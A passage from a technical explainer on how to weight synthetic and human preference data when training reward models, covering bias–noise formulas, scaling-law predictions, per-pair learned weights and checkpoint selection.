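B + d/m is the error from synthetic data alone, and d/n is the error from human data alone. To find the best weight, set the slope to zero:

2α × (B + d/m) − 2(1 − α) × d/n = 0

α* = (d/n) / (B + d/m + d/n)

So the best weight on synthetic data is the human-only error divided by the sum of the two single-source errors. Putting it back into the formula gives the lowest possible error:

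error at α* = (d/n) × (B + d/m) / (B + d/m + d/n)

This error is smaller than the error from either source alone. A small enough weight on the synthetic data helps however biased that data is. Jain and colleagues connect this to Stein's paradox, a classic result in statistics which shows that pulling an average towards an arbitrary point by the right amount can make it more accurate. But the formula for the right amount uses B, which a developer doesn't know.

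### Two examples

Take d = 100, with 1,000 human and 10,000 synthetic examples. The table compares a mild bias with one ten times as large.

| Training | Error with mild bias (B = 0.05) | Error with strong bias (B = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human data alone | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Synthetic data alone | 0.060 | 0.510 |
| Pooling | 0.050 | 0.422 |
| Equal source weights | 0.040 | 0.153 |
| Best source weight | 0.0375 (α = 0.625) | 0.084 (α = 0.16) |

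Pooling gives the synthetic data 91% of the weight. That works tolerably when the bias is mild, but when the bias is strong it produces four times the error of using human data alone. At the best weight, each human example counts as much as 1 + mB/d synthetic ones, which is 6 with mild bias and 51 with strong bias. Pooling is therefore optimal only when the synthetic data has no bias. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly finds that when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output and fresh real data, unweighted mixing is always suboptimal and can be extremely wasteful when synthetic data dominates.

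The formula also shows that, at the best weight, a synthetic dataset lowers the error by the same amount as d / (B + d/m) extra human examples, which is 1,667 examples with mild bias and 196 with strong bias. An infinite supply of synthetic data would raise these figures only to 2,000 and 200, so at this point a developer would gain far more from making the synthetic data less biased than from adding more of it.

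With mild bias, missing the best weight by 0.1 raises the error by only 0.0016, or about 4%. Developers can therefore miss the exact weight with little added error, but such small differences also make it hard to find by experiment. The error curve has a single dip, so it cannot produce the zigzag in Meta's ratio sweep.

### The best ratio for pooled data

Many developers don't weight their sources and only decide how many synthetic examples to add. If p is the synthetic share of the pooled data, the error becomes

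error = p²B + (1 − p) × d/n

and the best share is p = d/(2nB), as long as that is no more than 1. With strong bias and 1,000 human examples, the best share is 10%, or 111 synthetic examples, and the error is 0.095. Beyond 250 synthetic examples, pooling is worse than using the human data alone. With mild bias, adding synthetic examples always helps, though the error never falls below 0.05.

In a pilot, Shen and colleagues found that seven synthetic pairs per real pair could lower accuracy. This fits the pattern in which a large share of biased data hurts even if a small share would have helped.

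### Predicting the weight from separate runs

In most real tasks, error falls more slowly with extra data than it does in the averaging problem, and some of it never goes away. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a more general scaling law, a formula that predicts error from the amount of data. It predicts the excess error, which is the error above the best achievable level:

excess error ≈ α²F + [α² × S^(1/γ) + (1 − α)² × H^(1/γ)]^γ

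H is the excess error after training on human data alone. F is the excess error that would remain with unlimited synthetic data, and S is the additional error from having only m synthetic examples. The exponent γ describes how quickly error falls as data grows. When γ = 1, F = B, S = d/m and H = d/n, this is the formula for the averaging problem.

To use the formula, a developer trains models on human data alone at several dataset sizes and fits a curve of the form A + C × n^(−γ) to their errors, where A is the estimated best achievable error. The developer then does the same with synthetic data alone, still testing on human data, and takes F from the level at which that curve flattens. With these values, the developer can predict the error for every weight without training on any mixtures.

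Jain and colleagues tested the predictions on four kinds of data, averaging ten runs for each combination of dataset sizes and weight:

- For film reviews, they used IMDB reviews as the real data and either Rotten Tomatoes film reviews or Goodreads book reviews as the substitute.
- For photographs, they combined two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, that share no images or categories.
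- For cancer, they predicted how long female patients would go without their disease progressing, using male patients as the substitute.
- They also ran simulations in which they could control the difference between the sources.

The formula matched the measured error well for most combinations. On the film reviews, training on the best-weighted mixtures consistently gave better results than training on either source alone, while pooling the data without weights sometimes gave worse results as more substitute data was added. The photograph experiment is the closest to using machine-labelled preference data. The CIFAR-100 images had different categories from CIFAR-10, so Jain and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used it to relabel the CIFAR-100 images. But none of the experiments involved a reward model.

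The fitted exponents were far from those of the averaging problem. On the photographs, γ was about 0.40, so ten times as much data cuts the excess error by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10. The formula also uses one exponent for both sources, though Jain and colleagues often measured somewhat different exponents for the two. Using the exponent from the real data worked reasonably well, but they expect the formula to fail if the difference is large.

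The estimate of the best achievable error can also change the best weight considerably. When γ = 1, the best weight for the synthetic data is the human-only excess error divided by the sum of the two excess errors. Suppose a reward model has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.60 when trained on human pairs and 0.62 when trained on synthetic pairs. The synthetic data should get a weight of 0.42 if the best achievable loss is 0.55, but only 0.25 if it is 0.59. People often disagree about preference pairs, so the best achievable loss is well above zero and hard to estimate.

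A developer can avoid this problem by training at several weights and choosing the one with the lowest error on held-out human data. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, this came close to the best weight. The method takes more training runs and holds back human examples that could have gone into training.

### When to leave synthetic data out

A bound from 2010 seems to contradict the claim that a little synthetic data always helps. It comes from research on domain adaptation, which deals with training a model on one kind of data for use on another. The bound is an upper limit on the error of a classifier trained with the same weighted loss. Leaving out constants, the part that depends on the weight is

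α × A + √(d × (α²/m + (1 − α)²/n))

Here A measures how different the two sources are, and d measures how flexible the classifier is. Increasing α slightly from 0 raises the left-hand term at a rate of A and lowers the square root at a rate of √(d/n). If n is greater than d/A², the left-hand term rises faster than the square root falls, and the bound is lowest when the developer ignores the synthetic data, even if the supply of it is infinite. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values chosen to resemble an experiment on Amazon product reviews, the threshold is about 3,130 examples from the target distribution.

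Bias adds α²B to the error in the averaging problem but α × A to the bound, so a small weight makes it negligible only in the averaging problem. The bound has to cover the worst case, so the weight that minimises it may not minimise the actual error. Jain and colleagues consider bounds of this kind too imprecise to show the full benefit of weighting. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) found that a traditional bound implied either excluding synthetic data or using it without limit, which didn't match their experiments. Their own analysis predicts a U-shaped curve with a best ratio in the middle, and they report the same shape in tests on photographs and brain scans.

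The disagreement hardly matters for a developer with plenty of human data. With strong bias and 100,000 human examples, the averaging formula gives the 10,000 synthetic examples a weight of 0.2% and lowers the error by 0.2%, so ignoring them would be simpler and almost as accurate.

### The best weight changes with the amount of data

A ratio tuned on a tenth of the data can be badly wrong for the whole dataset. The table shows the averaging problem with mild bias and ten synthetic examples for every human one, varying only the total amount of data.

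| Human examples | Synthetic examples | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at a weight of 0.625 | Error with human data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.130 | 0.199 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.625 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.0084 | 0.0213 | 0.0100 |

A developer who found the weight of 0.625 with 1,000 human examples and kept it for 10,000 would get more than twice the error that human data alone would give. More data reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias accounts for a growing share of the error and the synthetic data should get less weight.

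In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed that if the synthetic share stays fixed while the dataset keeps growing, the error stops falling at a level set by the bias, and that even a 1% share can cause this. They also tested Jain and colleagues' weighted loss. With 10,000 real examples in 100 dimensions, the best weight on the synthetic data was close to zero in both theory and simulation. Jain and colleagues recommend weighting, while Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues warn that it doesn't prevent collapse. Both conclusions follow from the averaging formula, in which the best weight always helps but shrinks towards zero as human data accumulates.

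Theories differ on how quickly the best ratio should fall as the human set grows. For pooled data in the averaging problem, the best number of synthetic examples levels off at about d/(2B), so doubling an already large human set roughly halves the best ratio. In the regression model of Shidani and colleagues, this number keeps growing, but more slowly than the human set. With ten times as many human examples, it rises about sixfold, so the best ratio falls by around 40%.

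Hauptvogel and colleagues' rough results on UltraFeedback partly fit the prediction that the best number of added pairs is constant. Converting their best ratios to counts gives about 2,100 added pairs with 968 original labels and about 1,900 with 2,419, but only about 500 with 4,828.

If only the synthetic set grows, its best weight rises. With mild bias and 1,000 human examples, the weight rises from 0.625 at 10,000 synthetic examples to a ceiling of 0.67. Experiments on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of general text, suggest another reason for the best weight to shift toward synthetic data. As a training run gets longer, the model sees a small, high-quality dataset more times and learns less from each repetition.

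Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles with text from the wider web. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture in the full run was 85% web text, but in runs one-sixteenth as long, the best mixture had no web text. They removed most of this error by also cutting both datasets to a sixteenth of their size, so that the short runs repeated the Wikipedia articles as often as the full run. The prediction was then within 10 percentage points of the best mixture, though for the smallest model the correction made the prediction worse.

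This result also counts somewhat against the averaging formula. Under the formula, cutting both datasets by the same factor should raise the best weight on the biased source, but Zhou and colleagues saw only modest shifts in their larger models. The formula may therefore overstate how quickly the best weight changes in large neural networks.

The best ratio may depend less on model size than on dataset size. In the pretraining experiments of *Domain2Vec* (2025), the ranking of mixtures on a given validation set was nearly the same for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. However, Dohmatob and colleagues found that larger models usually suffer more from biased synthetic data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the best share of rephrased web text stayed at about 30%, but the best share of some other kinds of synthetic text was often below 5% in small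 runs and rose with scale. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) accounts for such changes with a formula that includes both model size and dataset size. It fits the formula to small runs and uses it to predict the best mixture for larger models.

### Does the theory fit reward models?

The closest match is a reward model in which only a final layer is trained on top of an unchanged language model. The Bradley-Terry loss then becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' internal representations. Jain and colleagues prove that for smooth losses like this one, when there are many more examples than parameters, the best weight is again approximately the human-only excess loss divided by the sum of the two excess losses.

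This result replaces B with a measure of how strongly the synthetic pairs pull the model away from the settings that best predict human preferences. If the synthetic labels follow the same probabilities as people's labels, and the final layer can represent those probabilities, the pull is zero even when the answers are unusual. This supports RMBoost's approach of accepting a shift in the answers in exchange for better labels. The result fits full fine-tuning less well, because full fine-tuning adjusts billions of parameters using tens of thousands of pairs.

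Meta's sweep allows a rough check of the rule. On RewardBench, the judge trained on human data alone was wrong 14.4% of the time, and the one trained on synthetic data alone 16.5%. If more data could eliminate all of these errors, the rule would give the synthetic data a weight of 0.47 and predict a score of 92.3. But the 1:1 mixture scored 84.2, and no mixture scored above 85.8.

The rule does much better if most of the errors would remain no matter how much of this data we used. With an unavoidable error of 13%, the best weight is 0.29 and the predicted score is 86.0. But this works only because we chose the 13% to fit, and the predicted gain over human data alone is 0.4 points, which is too small for RewardBench to detect. Also, the rule applies to smooth losses, not to accuracy, and a bias can raise the loss without changing the accuracy.

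Another assumption is that the human examples come from the target distribution. HelpSteer2 was not drawn in the same way as RewardBench, so both of Meta's sources were biased relative to that test. Opposite biases can sometimes cancel when the sources are mixed. If human annotators overvalue length by 0.2 and a labelling model undervalues it by 0.1, giving the synthetic data two-thirds of the weight removes the bias. This kind of best ratio would not shrink as the datasets grew. But a developer couldn't find it by validating on more labels from the same annotators, because those labels would have the same bias.

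The theory also treats examples as independent, although preference datasets often contain several pairs for the same prompt. If each prompt has k pairs and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then m pairs reduce noise only as much as m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent pairs. With ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 synthetic pairs reduce noise only as much as about 1,800 independent ones. This lowers the best weight in the example with mild bias from 0.625 to 0.49.

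Finally, developers usually care less about a reward model's prediction error than about how much it improves a language model's answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured that improvement in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model, used the small models to improve the choice of answers, and scored the results with the large one. If the answers can change enough to benefit from a better reward model, the improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would then make the improvement about 12% larger.

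That curve keeps rising slowly and never levels off, but Jain and colleagues' method starts by fitting curves that level off. Their formula might still predict a reward model's loss, but a developer who applied it to the improvement in answers would be fitting a curve of the wrong shape. Aouad and colleagues used only one source of labels, so their results don't provide a formula for mixtures to replace it.

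### Changing the order or correcting the bias

Some methods try to use synthetic data without accepting a fixed amount of its bias. One trains on the synthetic data first and the human data afterwards. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) compares this with shuffling the two together. Its two data sources have the same kind of inputs but different labels, much as when a language model relabels real preference pairs.

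When the data is shuffled and a fixed share p is synthetic, the error levels off at roughly p² times the squared mismatch between the sources. Training on the synthetic data first and the human data second removes this floor, because the synthetic data affects only the starting point of the human stage, and its influence fades as human examples accumulate. This doesn't beat human data alone if the synthetic labels are so bad that the human stage starts from a worse position than it would have without them. Li and Zou prove these results for a linear model trained on each example once, which is much simpler than fine-tuning a reward model.

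Another option is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* warns that adding a few human pairs to a large set of AI-labelled ones does not generally correct the AI's bias. Its method has the labelling model label the human pairs too, so that each of them has both kinds of label:

corrected loss = (loss on synthetic pairs) − (loss on human pairs with AI labels − loss on human pairs with human labels)

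Human pairs on which the human and synthetic labels agree cancel out, so the correction comes only from disagreements. If the answers in the two datasets come from different models, the method also reweights the human pairs to match the synthetic ones. The human set must still be large enough to estimate the correction accurately, but the developer no longer has to choose a weight that balances bias against noise.

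In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, the corrected methods beat plain mixtures and came close to the results of training on human labels alone. Those tests trained language models directly on the pairs. The same subtraction would work with a reward model's Bradley-Terry loss, but these experiments did not test whether it helps there. A developer could also give each example its own weight, as Driss and colleagues do.

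## Can learned weights do better than a fixed ratio?

Learned weights can do better than counting every pair equally. Driss and colleagues tested a mixture that beat human data alone only when each pair had its own learned weight. They compared learned weights with equal weights but not with the best fixed ratio, so their experiment doesn't show whether learned weights can beat that ratio.

A fixed ratio gives every synthetic pair the same influence, whether its label is right or wrong. In the averaging problem with 1,000 human and 10,000 synthetic examples, suppose half of the synthetic examples are unbiased and the other half share one large error, giving the strong overall bias of B = 0.5. The best source weight leaves an error of 0.084. A developer who could find the biased half and set its weight to zero would have 6,000 unbiased examples and an error of 100/6,000, or about 0.017. But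 if all 10,000 synthetic examples had the same bias, separate weights couldn't improve on the best source weight. Learned weights can therefore do better only if synthetic pairs differ in quality and the developer has some way to tell which are better.

### How to learn a weight for each pair

Driss and colleagues use a small set of trusted pairs, the target set, to tell good training pairs from bad ones. They look for the weights that give the trained model the lowest average loss on the target set. The target pairs affect the model only through the weights. All weights start at 1, and the procedure then repeats four steps:

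1. Train the reward model on the weighted pairs for one segment, such as a tenth of a full pass through the data.
2. Calculate how much the target loss would change if each pair in that segment had counted slightly more. This is the metagradient.
3. Raise the weights of pairs that lowered the target loss, reduce the weights of pairs that raised it, and set any negative weight to zero.
4. Continue with the next segment. After a full pass, return the model to its starting point but keep the weights.

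With 155,577 pairs in batches of 128, a full pass takes about 1,215 updates, so a tenth of a pass is about 120. In some experiments, each weight moves up or down by 0.1 at a time. Each pair comes up once per pass, so over ten passes its weight can move from 1 to anywhere between 0 and 2.

The second step is easiest to follow if a segment is a single update and only the final layer of the model is training. Let xᵢ be the difference between the internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers in training pair i, and pᵢ the probability the model gives to that pair's label. Let x_T and p_T be the same quantities for a target pair, with p_T measured after the update. If η is the learning rate, then

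change in target loss per unit of weight on pair i = −η × (1 − pᵢ) × (1 − p_T) × (xᵢ · x_T)

The last term is positive if the two pairs push the model's scores in the same direction. Suppose x has two entries, which measure how much more accurate and how much longer the preferred answer is. In the target pair, the preferred answer is more accurate but shorter, so x_T = (1, −1). A training pair that rewards accuracy alone has x = (1, 0). Its product with x_T is 1, so its weight rises. A synthetic pair that rewards length alone has x = (0, 1). Its product is −1, so its weight falls. If the preferred answer is both more accurate and longer, the product is 0 and the weight stays the same.

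A single update shows only a pair's immediate effect, which later training may strengthen or undo. Driss and colleagues found that cutting the segments to about one update each made the method significantly worse. But in *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), which learned to filter general text for pretraining, looking two updates ahead worked about as well as looking further, up to eight. Spotting garbled text may not require looking as far ahead as judging whether a preference label will help.

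Longer segments take more memory because the computer works backwards through every update and needs the state of the model at each one. For a model with half a billion parameters, a single state takes about 6 gigabytes, including the two running averages that the optimiser keeps for each parameter. Storing 128 states would take 768 gigabytes.

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save only a few training states and recreate the others by rerunning parts of the training exactly. The simplest version needs about 14 saved states for 128 updates, but the computer has to do the training about eight times. They also found that ordinary training routines often gave infinite or useless metagradients, so a developer may have to change the routine before the method works.

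### Human pairs and Gemini's pairs

To test mixing, Driss and colleagues used 45,000 human pairs, 110,000 pairs labelled by Gemini 3 Flash, and both sets together. The reward model was a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The target set was Expert, the specialised prompts from Arena. They used 3,000 of its pairs to learn the weights and 547 others for the final test.

With equal weights, the human pairs gave the lowest test loss, followed by the mixture and then Gemini's pairs. With learned weights, Gemini's pairs came much closer to the human ones, and the mixture beat both. Driss and colleagues report this ordering and plot the losses, but don't state their values. With only 547 test pairs, a small lead would be weak evidence, since even accuracy, which is simpler to estimate than loss, would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

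The weighted models also used 3,000 human-labelled Expert pairs that the unweighted ones did not, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement from equal to learned weights comes from the method and how much from the extra data. The weighted mixture and the weighted human set both used these pairs, so comparing them gives better evidence that Gemini's labels added something useful.

Neither comparison includes a well-chosen fixed ratio. Pooling gave Gemini's pairs 71% of the total weight. In theory, a small enough weight on the synthetic data should help even when that data is heavily biased, so a mixture that gave Gemini's pairs 10% or 30% of the loss might have beaten the human data without any learned weights. Banerjee and colleagues also counted every pair equally, which limits what we can conclude from their finding that mixing usually didn't help.

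Gemini's labels matched the original human ones 68% of the time, so about 35,000 of its 110,000 labels contradicted what the user had chosen. Many of those may not be mistakes. If a typical user picks the majority's favourite 75% of the time, and Gemini's errors are unrelated to the user's, then 68% agreement means that Gemini picks the majority's favourite 86% of the time:

0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.14 ≈ 0.68

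On those assumptions, Gemini's labels would be more reliable than an individual user's. But training on Gemini's pairs worked less well than training on the human ones, even though there were more than twice as many of them. This suggests that Gemini's disagreements with people are at least partly consistent, since scattered errors would do less harm in a large dataset.

The learned weights imply their own mixture ratio. For instance, if Gemini's pairs ended with an average weight of 0.5 and the human pairs with 1.2, the two sources would contribute almost equally to the loss. Driss and colleagues don't report these averages, so a developer can't copy the implied ratio and check whether it works as well as the individual weights.

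They do show how the weights changed in a test with pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. They mixed 10,000 of these with 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary human pairs. The flagged pairs' weights gradually fell during training, even though the method wasn't given the flags. In almost all of the mixtures, learned weights restored the performance lost by including the flagged pairs.

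### Results on Expert and STEM

On Expert, which is in-distribution for the human pairs, learned weights lowered the test loss at every human training set size Driss and colleagues tried. With all 155,577 human pairs, though, only the first few weight updates helped, and later ones overfitted the target set. The method adjusted more than 50 weights for every target pair, which makes overfitting easy.

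The improvement on STEM, the out-of-distribution test, was large. A reward model trained on all the human pairs with equal weights had a test loss of 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 it would get by giving both answers a 50% chance. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct answers rose from 51.5% to 57.3%.

A reward model's loss can fall without its verdicts becoming more accurate. Suppose a model is right on 70% of pairs and always separates the two answers by 2 points. Its loss is 0.73. If we shrink every gap to 0.85 points, the loss falls to 0.61, although the model picks the same answer in every pair. Driss and colleagues report losses but not accuracies for Expert and STEM, so part of the gain may come from smaller gaps between scores.

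A separate experiment shows that learned weights can improve rankings as well as caution. Driss and colleagues used reward models to rank the language models on Arena by the average score of their answers, then compared this ranking with the one from people's votes. Shrinking all the scores would leave the ranking unchanged, so caution alone could not improve it. Over nine splits, each tested on language models held out from training, the median rank correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights tuned to the usual loss, and 0.95 with weights tuned to the ranking itself. Training the reward model directly on the ranking worked badly. In one comparison, it reached a correlation of 0.33, while ordinary training reached 0.54.

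Dropping the worst pairs is simpler and achieves a good part of the improvement. Driss and colleagues used TRAK, which estimates each training pair's effect on the target loss, to discard the lowest-scoring 10% of the human pairs. The STEM loss fell to 0.619, compared with 0.578 for learned weights in the same experiment. Discarding 90% raised it to 1.023. With another scoring method, TracIn, the preferred answer was the shorter one in 81% of the pairs left after the 90% cut, up from 40% in the full set. Strict filtering can create a length shortcut that the original data didn't have.

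### Should trusted pairs go into training instead?

A developer with some trusted pairs could add them all to the training data, use them all to learn weights, or use some to learn weights and train on the rest. Driss and colleagues compared these options using 33,000 human pairs from Arena and up to 6,796 STEM pairs. Using 250 STEM pairs to learn weights and training on the rest gave the lowest test loss for every number of STEM pairs tested.

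At the smallest budget, about 1,700 STEM pairs, this meant giving up around 15% of the trusted training data to get better weights on everything else. At the full budget, it meant giving up less than 4%. This makes learned weights much more practical, since a developer needs to set aside only a few hundred pairs. But the training data in this test was all human, and Driss and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on the mixture with Gemini's labels. On that mixture, adding 3,000 human pairs to the training data might have come closer to matching the benefit of using 3,000 pairs to learn weights.

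### Weights from text embeddings

A weight learned for one pair says nothing about a new pair. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that calculates a weight from the text. An OpenAI model converts the prompt and each answer into embeddings of 1,536 numbers. Joined together, they form a list φ of 4,608 numbers, and the weight is

w = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b))

The method learns the 4,608 numbers in a and the single number b using the same four steps. The formula keeps every weight positive. In tests with 45,000 Arena pairs and up to 2,000 STEM pairs, this rule gave about the same loss as separate weights and required learning roughly a tenth as many numbers.

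The rule also worked on new pairs. Driss and colleagues learned it with a half-billion-parameter model on 45,000 Arena pairs and 5,000 STEM pairs, then applied it to the full Arena set of 155,577 pairs to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three larger models did better than with equal weights. Separate weights learned with the small model also worked for the larger models when the training pairs stayed the same. In the ranking experiment, a rule learned on 50,000 pairs and applied to 92,000 raised the correlation from 0.648 to 0.915, close to the 0.925 from separate weights.

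These larger transfers used human labels, so they don't show that the rule can sort good synthetic labels from bad ones. The rule has no input for who labelled a pair, so if a person and Gemini prefer the same answer to the same prompt, both pairs get the same weight. It also adds separate contributions from the prompt and the two answers, then converts the total into a weight, so it can't easily account for whether an answer suits its prompt. A developer with mixed data could add the source as another input, but that version is still untested.

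*Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with learned weights. The paper studies networks that calculate weights for training examples, using an objective in which all the weights share a fixed total. As the examples with the largest estimated benefit gain weight, the others need a larger estimated benefit to gain any. In the mathematical limit, one example gets all the weight. In practice, most weights shrank towards zero, and the networks became worse at recognising harmful examples the longer they trained.

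The networks also learned shortcuts. Du and colleagues added a feature that identified safe examples in the training data but harmful ones in new data. Late in training, one network was 76% accurate on the examples it had seen and 32% accurate on new ones. When they used networks trained with this objective on one dataset to find harmful examples in another, the networks did worse on average than random selection.

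Training the network to predict each example's benefit separately, so that the weights no longer competed, solved much of the problem. Driss and colleagues' loss doesn't divide the weights by their total, so the same collapse may not occur. Their new pairs also came from the same site as the old ones, which is an easier test than a different dataset. A rule that works on next month's Arena votes might still fail on pairs labelled by another model.

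### One learned weight per dataset

Learning a single weight for each dataset amounts to learning the mixture ratio. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 12-billion-parameter reward model and five datasets. The method started with estimated weights, which were higher where the model was uncertain and lower where its prediction contradicted the label. It then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on validation pairs.

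| Training method | Pairs for training | Pairs for validation | Hours per pass | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60,000 | – | 2.4 | 85.6 |
| Estimated weights only | 60,000 | – | 2.4 | 86.7 |
| Learned weights only | 50,000 | 10,000 | 3.5 | 89.4 |
| Estimated, then learned | 50,000 | 10,000 | 3.5 | 91.5 |

All four models had the same 60,000 pairs available, so the 5.9-point gain doesn't come from extra data. It is far outside sampling error on RewardBench. But some of it could come from how the model's twelve outputs are combined into one score, which Zhang and colleagues also chose using the validation pairs.

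The weights rose for both a human-annotated dataset, HelpSteer2 (from 0.26 to 0.32), and a synthetic one, Magpie (from 0.22 to 0.31). The weight for OpenAssistant2, which is also human-annotated, fell from 0.13 to 0.07. A single ratio of synthetic to human data would have treated HelpSteer2 and OpenAssistant2 alike and missed the larger difference, which was within the human data.

This experiment also doesn't compare the learned weights with a tuned fixed ratio. But because the method learns only five weights, a developer could probably find similar ones by trying a few mixtures. The result is therefore good evidence against equal weights, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether each pair needs its own weight.

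### Three theorems about selecting data

Driss and colleagues prove three results for a simpler problem, in which a linear model learns from a large source set and a small target set. Instead of assigning gradual weights, the method keeps less than half of the source examples, choosing the subset that gives the lowest target loss. The alternative is to train on all the source data, or on a random part of it, and then fine-tune on the target set.

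In the first result, about half of the source labels have a small error linked to an irrelevant feature. As the source set grows, training on the selected subset brings the model's error to zero. Fine-tuning leaves an error that never disappears, because the target set is too small to undo what the model learned from the wrong labels. Selection has the same advantage here as in the averaging example, where the developer could drop the biased half.

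The second result concerns very large label errors. As they grow, the method picks only correctly labelled examples with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2n(½ − α)²)

where n is the number of source examples and α is the share selected. With 1,000 examples and a share of 45%, this is 99.3%. Most of the remaining risk is that the source set doesn't contain enough correct examples to fill the subset.

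The third result assumes that all labels are correct. Selection can still help if the target examples vary in different ways from the source examples, because it changes which features the model learns best. If both sets vary in the same way, selection provably does no better than training on everything. Learned weights should therefore help little when the training pairs already have good labels and resemble the target.

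All three proofs assume that the method finds the best of all possible subsets, which is infeasible for any real dataset. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) contains a similar result for DPO. Under ideal conditions, weights tuned on clean preferences make training on noisy labels equivalent to training on clean ones, but the exact weights depend on error rates that nobody knows in practice.

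### Computing, trusted data and the choice of target

The extra computing is modest for a small reward model. With 77,000 human pairs, Driss and colleagues needed 58 GPU-hours to reduce the STEM loss to 0.635. In another test with 30,000 pairs, the method gave the best results for the computing it used only after at least four passes, so a developer with less computing available may do better with simple filtering. For larger models, it makes sense to learn the weights on a small model and reuse them, as Calian and colleagues did for pretraining. Learning their filter took about 58% of the computing needed to train one billion-parameter model, but the filter worked for models of several sizes.

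The trusted pairs can cost more than the computing. At $3 per GPU-hour, 58 hours would cost about $175. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human pair, the 6,796 STEM target pairs would cost about $8,800, and qualified annotators would probably charge more. Setting aside only 250 pairs would reduce this to $325. Driss and colleagues also used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop training.

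Better target data can be worth the money. With 50,000 training pairs, Zhang and colleagues raised the RewardBench score from 90.2 to 91.5 by increasing their validation set from 3,500 to 10,000 pairs. They warn that wrong labels in the validation set can lead to poor weights. If the trusted annotators overvalue long answers, for example, the method will raise the weights of pairs that reward length. It could then give too little weight to synthetic pairs that would have corrected the bias.

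Weights that suit one target can also be wrong for another. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated weights can favour narrow signals over broad generalisation. Driss and colleagues tested their weighted models mainly on the domain they had tuned the weights for, so their STEM results don't show whether the models became worse at judging ordinary conversation.

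Using several targets can reduce this risk. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) describes a method that weights a reward model's training datasets using several validation sets. It looks for weights at which no validation loss can fall without another rising. There are usually many such weightings, so the developer still has to decide how much each target matters.

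## How should a checkpoint be chosen when the training data are mixed?

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Developers save several and keep one, usually the one that does best on validation pairs, which they hold back from training. When the training data are mixed, one checkpoint can do best on the human validation pairs and another on the synthetic ones. If the reward model is meant to predict human preferences, there are good reasons to choose the one that does best on the human pairs. But a few hundred pairs are often too few to show which checkpoint is better when their accuracy differs by only a percentage point or two, and keeping the last checkpoint may work just as well.

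### Accuracy can peak at different times

Suppose a developer has 10,000 human pairs and 50,000 synthetic ones, and fills each batch of 128 with 64 from each source. One pass through the human pairs takes about 156 updates and one pass through the synthetic pairs about 781, so the model trains on every human pair five times during its first pass through the synthetic pairs. It may have started to memorise the human pairs after the second pass, around update 312, while it was still learning from new synthetic pairs. Accuracy would then peak earlier on held-out human pairs than on held-out synthetic pairs, so no checkpoint would be best on both.

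Pooling the data removes the difference in repetition, but accuracy on synthetic and human pairs can still peak at different times. Synthetic pairs made with the same recipe share patterns, such as a typical flaw in the rejected answer. As the model learns these patterns, its accuracy on held-out pairs from that recipe can keep rising even after it has stopped improving at predicting people's choices.

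Wang and colleagues' scores for the judges from Meta's five rounds of synthetic training give an idea of how much the best stopping point can depend on the test. Each round was a separate training run, so the judges are not checkpoints from a single run, but anyone choosing among the five would face the same problem.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
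| HelpSteer2 validation, average accuracy | 68.4 | 69.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| HelpSteer2 validation, correct in both orders | 59.4 | 58.8 | 61.1 | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| MT-Bench, agreement with people | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| RewardBench, overall | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning only | 82.6 | 81.7 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 81.0 |

The fourth judge scores highest on HelpSteer2, the first on MT-Bench and the fifth on RewardBench, although the third scores highest in RewardBench's Reasoning category. Some of these leads are probably due to chance. On HelpSteer2, for example, the fourth judge beats the fifth by about two pairs out of 530.

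### Meta's four validation sets

Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 updates when training judges on mixtures. They compared the checkpoints on HelpSteer2's validation split, held-out synthetic reasoning pairs, and two sets they called out-of-distribution, one of safety pairs and one of coding pairs. They used RewardBench only to report the chosen checkpoint's score.

| Validation set | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
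|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 validation split | Whether the judge agrees with people about general chat | Skill at judging code, which Nvidia tried to filter out |
| Held-out synthetic reasoning pairs | Whether the judge is still learning from the synthetic data or has begun to memorise it | Whether people would agree with the labels |
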